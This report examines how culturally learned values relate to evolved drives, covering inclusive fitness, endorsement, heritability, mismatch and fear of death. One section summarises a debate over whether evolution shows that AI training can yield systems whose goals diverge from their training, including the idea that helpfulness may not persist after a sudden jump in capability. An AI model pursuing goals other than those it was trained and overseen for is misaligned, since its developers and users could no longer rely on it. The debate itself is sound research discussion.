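# Evolved drives and endorsed values: whether culturally transmitted goals can override evolution, and how long they last

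## Drives, goals, endorsed values and fitness

Natural selection left people with hunger, lust, fear of injury and other motives that develop in nearly everyone. People also learn aims from parents, teachers, friends and strangers, and some of these aims lead them to have fewer children or even to die. Evolutionary psychologists, demographers and moral philosophers have each studied part of what happens when a learned aim conflicts with an inherited motive.

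A hypothetical soldier holds a post where he expects to die so that the rest of his unit can get away. He is frightened and wants to run, but he stays. A hypothetical woman in her forties has no children, never wanted any, and is glad of it. Both acted on ideas they got from others, he on duty and country and she on a picture of a good life without children. Both seem to have behaved in a way that natural selection should have eliminated. Whether they did, and in what sense, depends on distinctions that everyday talk of "instinct" blurs.

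### Fitness, and what people want

Natural selection happens when individuals differ, offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. A gene can also spread because its carrier helps relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. To account for this, Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, defined inclusive fitness, which is roughly an individual's effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations. It equals the number of adult offspring the individual would raise without help or harm from others, plus its effects on other individuals' reproduction, with each effect multiplied by a fraction for kinship. The fraction is one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for cousins and zero for strangers.

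Suppose the soldier would have raised two children had he run. If his stand saves one brother who goes on to raise two, the gain is half of two, or one, against a loss of two. Saving two such brothers or eight such cousins would make the gain equal the loss, hence the joke by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, retold by Khan, in *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. If the men who get away are strangers, the gain is zero. The same calculation applies to the woman. Each extra child her sister raises because of her help counts as half a child of her own, so to break even she would have to make possible two nieces or nephews for every child she forgoes.

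Biologists still disagree about how accurate this accounting is. It assumes that each individual's reproductive success can be split into separate contributions, each credited to a single actor. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with critics that real populations are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly, but argues that it holds approximately under the weak selection that Hamilton thought responsible for complex adaptations. The dispute matters for precise calculations, but it hardly affects the case of a man who dies childless for strangers, unless his death brings his relatives some reward.

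Neither the soldier nor the woman is calculating fitness, and nor is anyone else. Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, point out that fitness depends on what happens over more than a lifetime, so nobody could use it to guide their decisions. People respond to more immediate things, such as hunger and a feeling of security. For example, herders in the arid north of Kenya keep both goats and camels, and add camels as they get richer, even though goat herds grow three times as fast. A household with a mixed herd, mostly of camels, has a nearly 70% chance of lasting over the long term, against 0.4% for a household with goats alone. Past selection may explain why people dread a year without food, but a herder feels that dread without thinking about fitness. Biologists call the evolutionary explanation of a motive "ultimate"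 and the explanation in terms of what happens inside the person "proximate", and both can be true of the same act.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call it a "seductive error" to conclude that, because evolution tends to increase fitness, organisms must be striving for fitness. They also insist that only past conditions can explain an adaptation, since selection cannot respond to conditions that have not yet occurred. Following their reasoning, this report defines an *evolved drive* as a motive that develops reliably in people because it raised fitness in ancestral environments. Such a drive may have no effect on fitness now, or may lower it, which biologists call environmental mismatch.

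A *culturally transmitted goal* is an aim that a person acquires from other people by imitation, teaching or persuasion. It differs from a drive in its origin, but it still depends on biology, because people need evolved abilities to learn anything from each other. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, argue that selection favoured those abilities where it was hard to learn on one's own and where the environment changed considerably, but not so fast that the older generation's ways became useless.

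### Endorsement

The soldier wants both to run and to stay, and nothing so far explains why staying should count as more truly his. The usual starting point is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which separates wanting to do something from wanting to be moved by that want. Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the wish to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this higher want a second-order volition. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", may have the same conflicting wants but does not care which one he acts on. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him, but the wanton cannot say this because he sided with neither want.

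On this account, the soldier endorses staying because he wants his wish to stay to prevail over his wish to run. A person can also endorse a desire without a struggle. Frankfurt remarks that some people want to be kind and are kind without effort, and the woman who is content without children may be like them.

The best-known difficulty is explaining why a higher-order desire should have the authority to represent the person. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are just more desires, so introducing them only adds to the conflict. A person could be a wanton about those too, and appealing to a third or fourth order only moves the problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that a decisive commitment ends it, since someone who identifies with a desire without reservation has settled all the higher-order questions at once. Watson finds this arbitrary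 because it amounts to refusing to consider any further orders. Frankfurt had himself allowed, in a footnote, that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and that these express evaluations only in the sense of being preferences. He later conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

Watson proposes that a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. Watson argues that people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they would like to be moved by. He illustrates the difference between valuing and desiring with two men who abstain from sex because their values oppose their sexual drive. One thinks sex is good but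 abstinence is better for him, so he knows that he is giving something up. The other believes his urges are the devil's work and sees no loss in abstaining.

Watson also points out that people can learn a goal without endorsing it. A man brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may go on recoiling from it long after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. His desire to avoid divorce comes entirely from his culture, yet he does not value what it aims at. Conversely, people can endorse their drives, and most would think it a loss to have no appetite for food or sex.

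The instructor of a course at Pomona College asks students whether it matters if a person's wants fit together only because of upbringing. Frankfurt's account concerns how a person's wants relate to each other, and a thorough enough upbringing could arrange that. It is therefore safer to define an *endorsed value* more strictly, as a value its holder still approves of after reflecting on it and on where it came from. A soldier endorses his devotion if he still approves of it after learning how much of it came from drill and songs. This condition excludes values that last only as long as their holder is ignorant of their source, but it does not remove the difficulty, because the soldier judges his upbringing by standards that he also got from somewhere.

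A *value conflict* is a clash between an evolved drive and an endorsed value, whatever its effect on fitness. The soldier plainly has one, but the woman may not. If people inherited a desire for sex and a tenderness towards infants, but no wish for children as such, she may never have had to resist a drive, even though her loss of fitness by Hamilton's count could be as large as the soldier's.

### Learning from parents and from everybody else

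People learn goals from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults of their parents' generation (oblique transmission), and from their peers (horizontal transmission).

Only vertical transmission ties the spread of a goal to the number of children its holders have. Suppose that half the families in a village aim for two children and half aim for four, that all of them succeed, and that children copy their own parents and marry people who share their ideal. The two-child ideal falls from half of the village to a third in one generation, then to a fifth and a ninth in the next two. An ideal of having no children would disappear after one generation because its holders would have no children to learn it.

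When people also learn from those who aren't their parents, a goal's spread need not depend on how many children its holder has. A childless teacher with thirty pupils a year can pass on her outlook to far more people than a mother of ten can. Chudek and colleagues describe a young hunter who chooses the length of his arrows by averaging those of the three most successful hunters around, regardless of how many children those men have. Even a dead soldier can have imitators if people tell his story. Reproduction still matters because somebody has to have the children who become pupils, but it need not be the person whose goal they adopt.

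### What heritability measures

Parents pass on both genes and ideas. If the daughters of large families want large families, the resemblance alone does not show whether genes or ideas caused it. Researchers try to separate the two by estimating *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences.

The classic way to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is genetic is to compare identical and fraternal twins. Both kinds grow up in a shared home, but identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half. If identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the difference to genes, and they double it because it reflects only half of the genetic effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example in which the correlation in height is 0.95 between identical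 twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins. Twice the difference is 0.8, so genetic differences would account for 80% of the variation in height among those twins.

A trait with a heritability of 80% can still change greatly, because heritability measures only how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences. Suppose four women want 2, 4, 6 and 8 children, an average of 5. Genetic differences push each woman's wish up or down by 2, differences in circumstances push it up or down by 1, and the four women have the four possible combinations. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is 4 from genes plus 1 from circumstances, or 5 in all. Heritability is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. If a new ideal of family life then leads each woman to want two children fewer, they want 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the average drops to 3. The differences between the women haven't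 changed, so heritability is still 0.8, as it would be after a cultural change of any size that moved everyone equally.

A low heritability figure misleads in the opposite direction. Tooby and Cosmides point out that once everybody carries a gene, it no longer produces heritable differences between people, so studies of variation miss it. A drive that selection had built into the whole species could therefore have a heritability near zero. Heritability also doesn't show how a trait develops in any one person.

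Heritability does help predict how fast selection can act. Breeders and evolutionary biologists use the relation *R* = *h*²*S*, where *R* is the shift in the population average after one generation, *h*² is the heritability due to genes whose effects add up, and *S* is how far the parents of the next generation differ from the population average, counting each parent in proportion to offspring. If people who want more children have more, so that *S* is one child, and *h*² is 0.2, the average number of children wanted rises by 0.2 per generation, other things being equal. In the made-up case, a change of ideas lowered it by two within a single generation.

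### Override and recruitment

Suppose the soldier stays at his post until the end. His learned goal could have won out in two ways. In an *override*, a learned goal prevails over an active drive without the help of another evolved motive. The soldier believes that he ought to stay, and that conviction is enough. In *recruitment*, the learned goal prevails by engaging another evolved motive. Years of training may have taught him to feel about his comrades as he would about brothers, or he may be unable to bear their thinking him a coward. Attachment or the desire for status then outweighs his fear of death, and culture has directed that motive toward staying at his post.

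Override is much harder to establish than recruitment, because it requires ruling out every other evolved motive that might have contributed. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* starts from fifteen kinds of end-state that brought evolutionary benefits, including recognition of one's status. With a list that long, a determined sceptic can find a hidden motive behind nearly any sacrifice, and the claim that all learned goals work by recruitment risks becoming impossible to refute. It helps to look at cases where the most likely motives are absent, such as a soldier who stays though nobody will ever know, or one who stays despite having no friends in the unit.

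Part of the disagreement is philosophical. Watson contrasts Plato, who thought that judging a thing good is itself a source of motivation, with Hume, who thought that reason only works out how to satisfy desires a person already has. If Plato was right, the ability of values to override drives needs no special explanation. A follower of Hume can also accept that values override drives, but only by granting that learning can create a new desire with its own strength, rather than just directing an old desire at a new object.

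A learned goal can override a drive only if the drive is active. If the woman never felt any pull towards having children, her learned goal did not override a drive, though it may still have had a large effect on how many descendants she leaves.

This raises three questions. Can a learned goal override an evolved drive, or does it work only by drawing on another evolved drive? How long do such goals last, within a person's life and across generations? If they lower fitness, can selection reverse them because people who depart from them have more descendants or attract more imitators?

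## What a mismatch is, and whether evolution had an aim that people miss

Many aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels reflect such light even more strongly, so the insects lay their eggs on the panels and leave no offspring. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to explain what biologists mean by a mismatch. A mismatch requires a trait (attraction to polarised light), the environment in which it evolved (where water was what reflected such light), and a different environment in which the trait does harm that it did not do before. Researchers can test such explanations. When a team put white borders on the panels, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects, apparently because the insects respond only to large, unbroken reflecting surfaces.

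Lloyd and colleagues usually use "harm" to mean lower fitness, but they also allow it to mean lower welfare, so they would count a disease of old age as a mismatch even if it hardly changed how many descendants people left. Bourrat and Griffiths (2021), in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, point out that any claim of mismatch needs a measure of success and a reference environment. They find that researchers in evolutionary medicine consistently measure success by fitness. For mismatches that arise over evolutionary time, the measure is expected fitness, which is the average number of offspring an organism would have across the conditions its population meets. Being killed by a falling tree is bad luck and does not make an animal mismatched. Bourrat and Griffiths therefore reject the philosopher Cofnas's complaint that scientists have mostly worked without a clear definition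 of mismatch.

An environmental mismatch is a trait that raised fitness in past conditions and lowers it in present ones, whether or not anyone approves of it. The definition is clearer if it counts only fitness. If welfare counted too, almost any drive that people regretted could qualify, and mismatches would be hard to distinguish from value conflicts.

### Sugar, sex, strangers and children

*The Evolutionary Mismatch Hypothesis*, an article for psychologists, describes two ways modern life can mislead an evolved mechanism. The cue it responds to may have become more plentiful or intense, or may no longer come with the same benefit. Sugar is now more plentiful, and a taste for it, which helped people who struggled to get enough energy, now contributes to heart disease and diabetes. Lloyd and colleagues report that virtually everyone on a modern Western diet has some fatty deposits in their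 blood vessels, and that the least affected would be among the most affected in the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia, where people eat a largely pre-agricultural diet.

Identifying the trait at fault is harder. Bourrat and Griffiths discuss the hypothesis that people keep eating until they have had enough protein. Someone who needs 14 units of energy from protein gets them from 100 units of food that is 14% protein, along with 86 units from fat and carbohydrate. If the protein share falls to 12.5%, the same person has to eat 112 units of food, which includes 98 units from fat and carbohydrate. A liking for sweetness need not contribute to this 14% increase in fat and carbohydrate.

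The loss of fitness is not obvious either. Heart disease mostly kills people who have already had their children, so a craving for sugar can do great harm to health with little effect on the number of descendants. Doctors care about the illness whether or not it lowers fitness. Morris suggests that they use mismatch to guide the search for treatments, because the environmental causes of illness and of lower fitness are structurally similar.

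Whether the craving involves a value conflict depends on the person. A man who wants cake but wishes he did not has one. His sister may know the risks as well as he does and think cake is worth them. She has no conflict, even though she has the same drive in the same environment, with the same effect on her arteries.

Sexual desire used to lead to children fairly reliably, but a couple on the pill can satisfy it for thirty years without having any. If they would otherwise have raised a family, their desire does much less for their fitness than it did for their ancestors'. They approve of the desire rather than resisting it, and contraception lets them act on it without having children they don't want. A couple who use the pill only to space out their births may lose no fitness.

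Hostility to strangers is a more doubtful example, because people may not inherit it as a distinct drive. Suppose they do, and a man lives where successful raiders win land and can feed more children. His hostility may still raise his fitness. If he comes to believe that strangers deserve the same treatment as neighbours, and still believes it after thinking about where he got the idea, he rejects a drive that works as well as it ever did. An office worker who depends on strangers for a living might be worse off for the same hostility, and could reject it for the same moral reason.

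People can also reject part of what a drive leads to and keep the rest. Sotala (2023), in the discussion of his essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, imagines a tribal warrior who values being brave in combat and killing and enslaving his neighbours. Modern readers do not share these values, but Sotala thinks they are still drawn to power and prowess, and enjoy them in sport, games and fiction.

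Love of one's children raised fitness in the past and generally still does, and nearly all parents endorse it. Fitness is not their reason, as adoption shows. An unrelated child counts for nothing in Hamilton's sum, and the years spent on it are years not spent on relatives, yet adoptive parents do not regard their love as an error. They endorse a drive in circumstances where it no longer raises their fitness, just as the raider rejects one that does. (Whether either is right to do so is a further question, which fitness cannot settle.)

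### The argument that evolution failed

Some writers on AI treat contraception as evidence of a general danger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection optimised human beings for inclusive fitness.
2. Human beings do not pursue inclusive fitness.
3. So a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another.
4. So developers who train an AI for one thing may get an AI that wants another.

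Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, gave an influential account of how this could have happened to people. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why selection produced many separate wants when a single wish for fitness looks more efficient. He thinks a creature with only that wish is possible in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that starving creatures leave no offspring, and it would see no point in sex with birth control. But it would need to know a great deal about what causes reproductive success, and nobody had even the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

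Animals had been learning from rewards for millions of years before human ancestors could plan. Sugar eaten in autumn turns into fat, which keeps an animal alive through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. Animals didn't have to understand this. Those that found sugar pleasant ate more of it and left more young, and the pleasure came soon enough after eating for them to learn from it. Selection also favoured rewards for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. That took a fairly small change to the brain, whereas replacing all the rewards with a wish for fitness would have meant redesigning it, which selection cannot do quickly. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire", and he is glad of it. On his account, it isn't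 puzzling that a woman might enjoy sex, friendship and her work and have no children, since modern life lets her satisfy some of these desires without the others.

Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, has argued that the ability to reason did not bring people any closer to pursuing fitness. Humans can work out that food and sex spread their genes, which apes could not have done, but they still eat because they are hungry, and they invented condoms. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, quotes this argument to attack it.

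It is hard to dispute that people do not pursue fitness, if "pursue" means treating it as the goal. Anyone who did would gladly give up a lifelong love of music for one extra nephew. A critic of Sotala mentions sperm donors, some of whom have hundreds of offspring with no special qualification except an unusual urge to have them. Sperm banks reject most applicants, so fewer men could do this than the example suggests, but most men have never looked into it, and few would feel that they had missed the main purpose of their lives.

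Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with food as a leading example. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sweet and fatty things led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment, but that once technology gave them Oreos and Doritos, the small gap between what they pursued and what was good for them became large. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, takes the book's core claim to be that knowing a mind was produced by selection or training helps little in predicting what it will want in other conditions. On this reading, it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

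In this form, the argument depends much less on selection having had one overall goal. It requires a drive that led to one result in the old surroundings and leads to another in the new ones, which is very like a mismatch. Several of the published replies address the older, more ambitious form.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala denies that selection optimised people for fitness. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and has 100 moths. Of these, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none, so there are 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder mates all of the 36, along with 36 of the 48 and 8 of the 16 because they also look light enough. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, 5,400 of these carry the light variant and 2,600 the dark one. Each original light copy therefore produces an average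 of 45 copies and each dark copy 32.5, and the light variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

The figures 45 and 32.5 are the fitnesses of the two variants. The breeder was trying to get light moths and wasn't thinking about fitness. The figures only measure how strongly he favoured one variant over the other, and Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths spread in England's sooty industrial cities, where birds had trouble seeing them, and pale moths returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria gain by producing a toxin together with its antidote, until all the surviving bacteria have the antidote and the toxin is a waste of energy. The bacteria then lose the toxin and later the antidote, which makes the toxin useful again. Selection can even lower average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk takes light from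 its neighbours, but when every bush has become a tree, they shade one another and all bear less fruit. Sotala concludes that selection favoured many different traits at different times, and that there was no single goal for people to miss.

A defender of the argument replies in the essay's discussion that the traits were "not drawn from a hat". The breeder's choice of colour determines which moths leave offspring, whereas in a sooty city darkness spreads because dark moths survive better. Survival and reproduction, the defender argues, therefore explain every change of direction. The defender compares this with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go and would drop a tactic once its opponents could counter it, though it was always playing to win. Sotala answers that a winning board is always the same kind of thing, but selection first favours bacteria that make a toxin and later favours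 those that don't.

The defender seems right that all these cases have reproduction in common, but this does not show that reproduction was ever a goal that brains could have adopted. Reproduction explains in hindsight why some brains became common, while the brains themselves learned from sweetness, warmth and company. Tooby and Cosmides had already warned on these grounds against expecting organisms to strive for fitness. If the premise is only that traits spread because they helped genes to spread, Sotala's criticism does not refute it, but "failed" is then the wrong word because nothing was trying to spread genes.

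Sotala also thinks it misleading to say that people have abandoned what selection gave them. In his view they inherited desires for sex, for children and to look after children, among many others, and have always weighed these against each other. He cites anthropologists on the Aché, foragers in Paraguay who disposed of about a fifth of their children, and on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, among whom 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have far fewer than neighbouring farmers, whose children work. In a 2022 study, only 22% of the people polled neither had children nor wanted any.

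Sotala's critics object that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy. They also raise the case of the sperm donors. Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks in ancestral environments, so selection could not have favoured using them. He is right, but he also concedes much of the critics' point that people in new conditions follow their old desires and miss large gains in fitness.

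Later in the exchange, Sotala accepts that a behaviour can continue after it stops having the effect that selection favoured it for. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognisable by the standard of what selection favoured. His critic answers that the weaker claim is enough. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are not tied to any particular action, so people with new knowledge can act on them in ways as unprecedented as wiping out smallpox. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would have understood that project perfectly well and might have cheered the doctors.

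They agree that old drives can produce new behaviour but disagree about how much that behaviour can change. Sotala suspects that identities, tastes and ideals are learned strategies for satisfying "deep values" that stay much the same. His warrior might come to accept modern society once he saw that he could win love and respect there without killing anyone. On this view, learned goals generally work by recruiting old drives. Sotala offers this as his way of thinking about human values, and the smallpox example fits it but doesn't show that every learned goal works that way.

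### Whether human numbers show success

Cannell accepts that selection optimises for something, roughly the number of copies of a species' genes. He also grants that evolution did not make people think only about fitness, which he believes would have been a poor design, but he denies that the result was a failure. By his reckoning, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. Many individuals in every species leave no descendants, which is part of how selection works. If intelligence regularly led animals to stop reproducing, Cannell would expect to find traces of it, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. He adds that some people do aim at something close to fitness, such as noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines.

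The main reply is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large totals. The commenter TekhneMakre describes a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. With invented numbers, suppose animals leave one surviving offspring each when none of them carries the gene and 0.9 when all of them do, and carriers always leave 5% more than non-carriers. The gene spreads to the entire species, which then shrinks by a tenth every generation. A gene that helped the species but put its carriers at a disadvantage would disappear. TekhneMakre allows that selection comes closer to favouring totals while a species still has room to grow, but thinks this never lasts long.

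Cannell answers that selection acts on groups and species as well as on genes. A gene that ruins its carriers' population may vanish with it, and populations with some defence against such genes will outlast the others. He also argues that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure. His opponents respond that most selection takes place within species, and that choosing evolution's target after seeing the outcome makes failure impossible by definition.

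Cannell shows that a species can flourish even though few of its members care about fitness, which counts against inferring disaster from contraception alone. His evidence does not address the premise about what people pursue, because a population can grow when fewer children die, even if each couple wants fewer children. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence, because biologists know of only one species that has built cities and, as Cannell notes, people would not be here to discuss the matter if their ancestors had died out.

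### Selection over generations and learning within a life

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) accepts that human values have almost nothing to do with inclusive fitness, but denies that we can infer from this what to expect of AI. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour does not keep up. People who expect one often point to human history, in which a burst of technology followed a long period of slow evolution.

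Pope explains that burst by the difference between genetic and cultural evolution. In most species, what an animal learns during its life dies with it, and only a slight shift in gene frequencies carries over to the next generation. Humans also pass on part of what they learn. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while selection makes one in the same time. Pope calculates that even if only one in 10,000 of the brain's adjustments survives in the culture, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The number of adjustments per second is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

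Pope also objects to the picture of modern people as foragers living in a modern environment. A woman born in 1990 inherited a brain that learns and finds certain things rewarding, and her wants formed as that brain learned from the city around her. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as separate "training runs" of the same system on different data, and natural selection could not correct a person's wants as they formed during either run. How much genes can fix in advance is disputed, but if Pope is even partly right, evolved drives only partly determine what an adult wants, and much of the rest comes from other people.

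Pope thinks training an AI is not comparable to this, because developers adjust the system itself rather than select among billions of learners that start from nothing and then vanish. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, fairly summarizes Pope's position as the claim that evolution supports no side, including Pope's own. Some defenders of the analogy answer that training, like evolution, strengthens whatever gives better results at the time, regardless of what the system is coming to want. They think the important similarity is that success in one set of conditions does not determine what happens in another.

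These writers therefore draw different lessons for AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the intuition that continually selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. Soares expects that an AI's helpfulness today probably will not carry over to the future. Sotala sees human history as weak evidence for the opposite, because people still care about their children. Developers can also select consistently for one thing, whereas the criterion in nature kept changing. Cannell reads the same history as a success, and Pope would rather study AI systems directly. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker predicts that the goals of the first general AI will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. The other replies that experience contradicts this, because people train such systems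 for extremely specific tasks all the time.

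## Whether the fear of death is inherited or learned

The soldier at his post may be afraid in two ways. When shells land nearby, the sight and sound make him flinch before he has had time to think. The night before, with no shells in earshot, he may have lain awake dreading the thought that in a day's time he would not exist, a fear he can have only because he knows what death is.

"Fear of death" can mean flinching from immediate danger or dreading being dead, and the two may have different origins. If natural selection supplied only the flinching, then the dread is not an evolved drive, and a culture that persuades people not to mind being dead has replaced one learned attitude with another. It would override an evolved drive only if that persuasion also led people to stay where they were under shellfire.

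### Reactions to particular dangers

Some fears require very little learning. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, a review of why animals fear unfamiliar things, lists heights, looming shadows, moving objects and spiders among the triggers of innate fear. These fears are crude at first, because an inexperienced animal is safer avoiding everything long and slithering than avoiding only one venomous species. Experience later teaches it what it can ignore. Reacting to pain doesn't require an idea of death either, since a newborn baby will pull its foot away from a needle.

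*A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* describes experiments in which mice were put on a small platform they had never been on before. In the light, the mice began to tremble visibly when the platform was about 10 cm high, and they grew more fearful as it rose to about 20 cm. In the dark, the platform's height did not affect their behavior. Seeing the drop seems to have been enough to frighten the mice, without their having to learn about falling.

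Human babies are a harder case. The usual test is the visual cliff, a large table with a transparent plastic top. Tiles lie just under the plastic on one side and four feet below it on the other, so there seems to be a drop. Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) report in *The role of locomotion in psychological development* that babies can see the difference well before it bothers them. Six-month-olds who cannot yet crawl put out their hands to meet the surface when an adult lowers them towards the shallow side. Over the deep side they don't, and they land quite happily on their bellies.

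Babies become wary of heights after they start to crawl. Mothers report that new crawlers will go straight off a bed or a staircase unless someone stops them, but that within two to four weeks they hold back. To test whether moving about causes this change, researchers let some babies who could not yet crawl drive a small motorised seat with a joystick. When later lowered onto the visual cliff, these babies showed a larger difference in heart rate between the deep and shallow sides than babies without the practice. Anderson and colleagues think that babies who move themselves learn to balance partly by seeing nearby surfaces stream past at the edge of their vision, and that they feel unsteady at a drop because there is no nearby surface and the streaming almost stops. Babies seem to learn little from falls, since those who have fallen more are hardly more cautious.

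Other psychologists doubt that the babies are afraid. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that they avoid a drop because they can tell their bodies won't manage it. Medical Xpress (2012) reported an experiment with an adjustable drop. Experienced crawlers refused to go over the edge when the drop was too high for them, but babies who had just learned to walk tried to walk down even a 90 cm drop. Experienced walkers found another way down, such as backing or scooting.

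An inborn fear of heights should not disappear when a baby starts walking, so the behaviour of new walkers is strong evidence against one. The heart rates suggest that babies do develop something more than a judgement about footing, although a racing heart does not prove fear. Neither finding shows that the wariness comes from culture. Babies acquire it mostly through their own movement, but an evolved drive need not be present at birth, and because nearly all babies develop the wariness, it could still be one.

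Other people can influence how a baby reacts to a drop. In a well-known study that *Decisions at the Brink* describes, mothers stood across an apparent 30 cm drop from their one-year-olds and either smiled or looked frightened. Of the babies whose mothers smiled, 74% crossed, compared with none of those whose mothers looked frightened. *Decisions at the Brink* warns that the study has several problems, and babies were already unsure about a drop of that size.

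Snakes and spiders are the standard examples of an inborn human fear. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017) showed six-month-olds pictures of spiders and flowers matched for colour, size and brightness. They measured the babies' pupils, which widen with arousal. In 16 babies, the pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. The same babies' pupils widened by an average of 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish. The team suspected that the response to snakes had carried over to the fish, so they showed snakes to 16 new babies and fish to another 16. These babies' pupils widened by an average of 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish.

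The samples are small, the difference for snakes appeared only on the second attempt, and spiders, unlike flowers, are animals. Wide pupils may also indicate interest rather than fear. Denzer (2018), in a commentary also titled *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, adds that the team cited no zoological or fossil evidence that these animals had threatened early humans. LoBue and Adolph (2019), in *Fear in Infancy*, reject the traditional view that children's earliest fears are of snakes, spiders, heights and strangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren’t Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* reports a middle position, that people are born without these fears but learn them very quickly. Selection would then have supplied a readiness to learn these fears, which a child could pick up as easily from a frightened parent as from a snake.

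Suffocation is the clearest case of a danger that people fear without being taught to. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) had 64 healthy people inhale air containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35% carbon dioxide, without knowing which mixture they were getting. The higher the concentration, the worse they felt, and their descriptions matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

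This reaction can occur without the amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that is important for detecting outside threats. People who have lost it on both sides are less prone to fear than others. Yet when Feinstein and colleagues (2013) gave three such patients 35% carbon dioxide to inhale, the patients had panic attacks. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, recall that the patients gasped, pulled away and reported a fear of dying. They then injected two of the patients, who were identical twins, with a drug resembling adrenaline that makes the heart pound. Both became anxious, but only the twin who also felt short of breath panicked.

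The patients were adults who knew about death, so it is unsurprising that they thought of dying when they panicked. Their panic is good evidence that a bodily state can produce terror with no threat in sight. But the soldier lying awake is breathing normally, so a thought would have to produce his terror.

### When children learn what death is

A mature idea of death has several parts, and children acquire them separately. They must learn that the dead do not come back, that everyone will die, that all other living things die too, that a dead body no longer moves or feels, and that people die because their bodies stop working. According to the review *Children's understanding of death* (1984), most healthy children in modern urban societies come to understand between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent, ends all functions and happens to everyone. They usually understand permanence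 first, at about five, and the bodily causes last.

A three-year-old can therefore be terrified of a dog without fearing death in the soldier's second sense. Barrett and Behne (2005) describe the view of the psychologist Susan Carey and colleagues that children acquire the idea of death so late because they have no inborn equipment for reasoning about it and must first learn the relevant facts. Children do begin to see death as a biological event at about the age when they work out how the body keeps itself alive.

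What children learn about death depends partly on other people. Liu and Liu (2024), in *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, interviewed 114 five- and six-year-olds from one kindergarten in Henan, China, and gave their mothers a questionnaire. Children whose families talked openly about death scored higher on understanding what causes it but lower on understanding that everyone dies. Those with some experience of a death scored lower on understanding that it is permanent. Because the study tested many possible influences, some of these results may be due to chance.

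*Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children* (Slaughter and Griffiths, 2007) reports interviews with 90 children aged four to eight. Those with a more mature understanding of death were less afraid of it, even after allowing for age. This does not support the theory that children have an inborn fear of death that is triggered once they grasp the concept, since one might then expect fear to increase with understanding. Calmer children may find the subject easier to learn about, or a partial understanding may be more frightening, since a child who thinks that the dead lie awake underground has more to dread.

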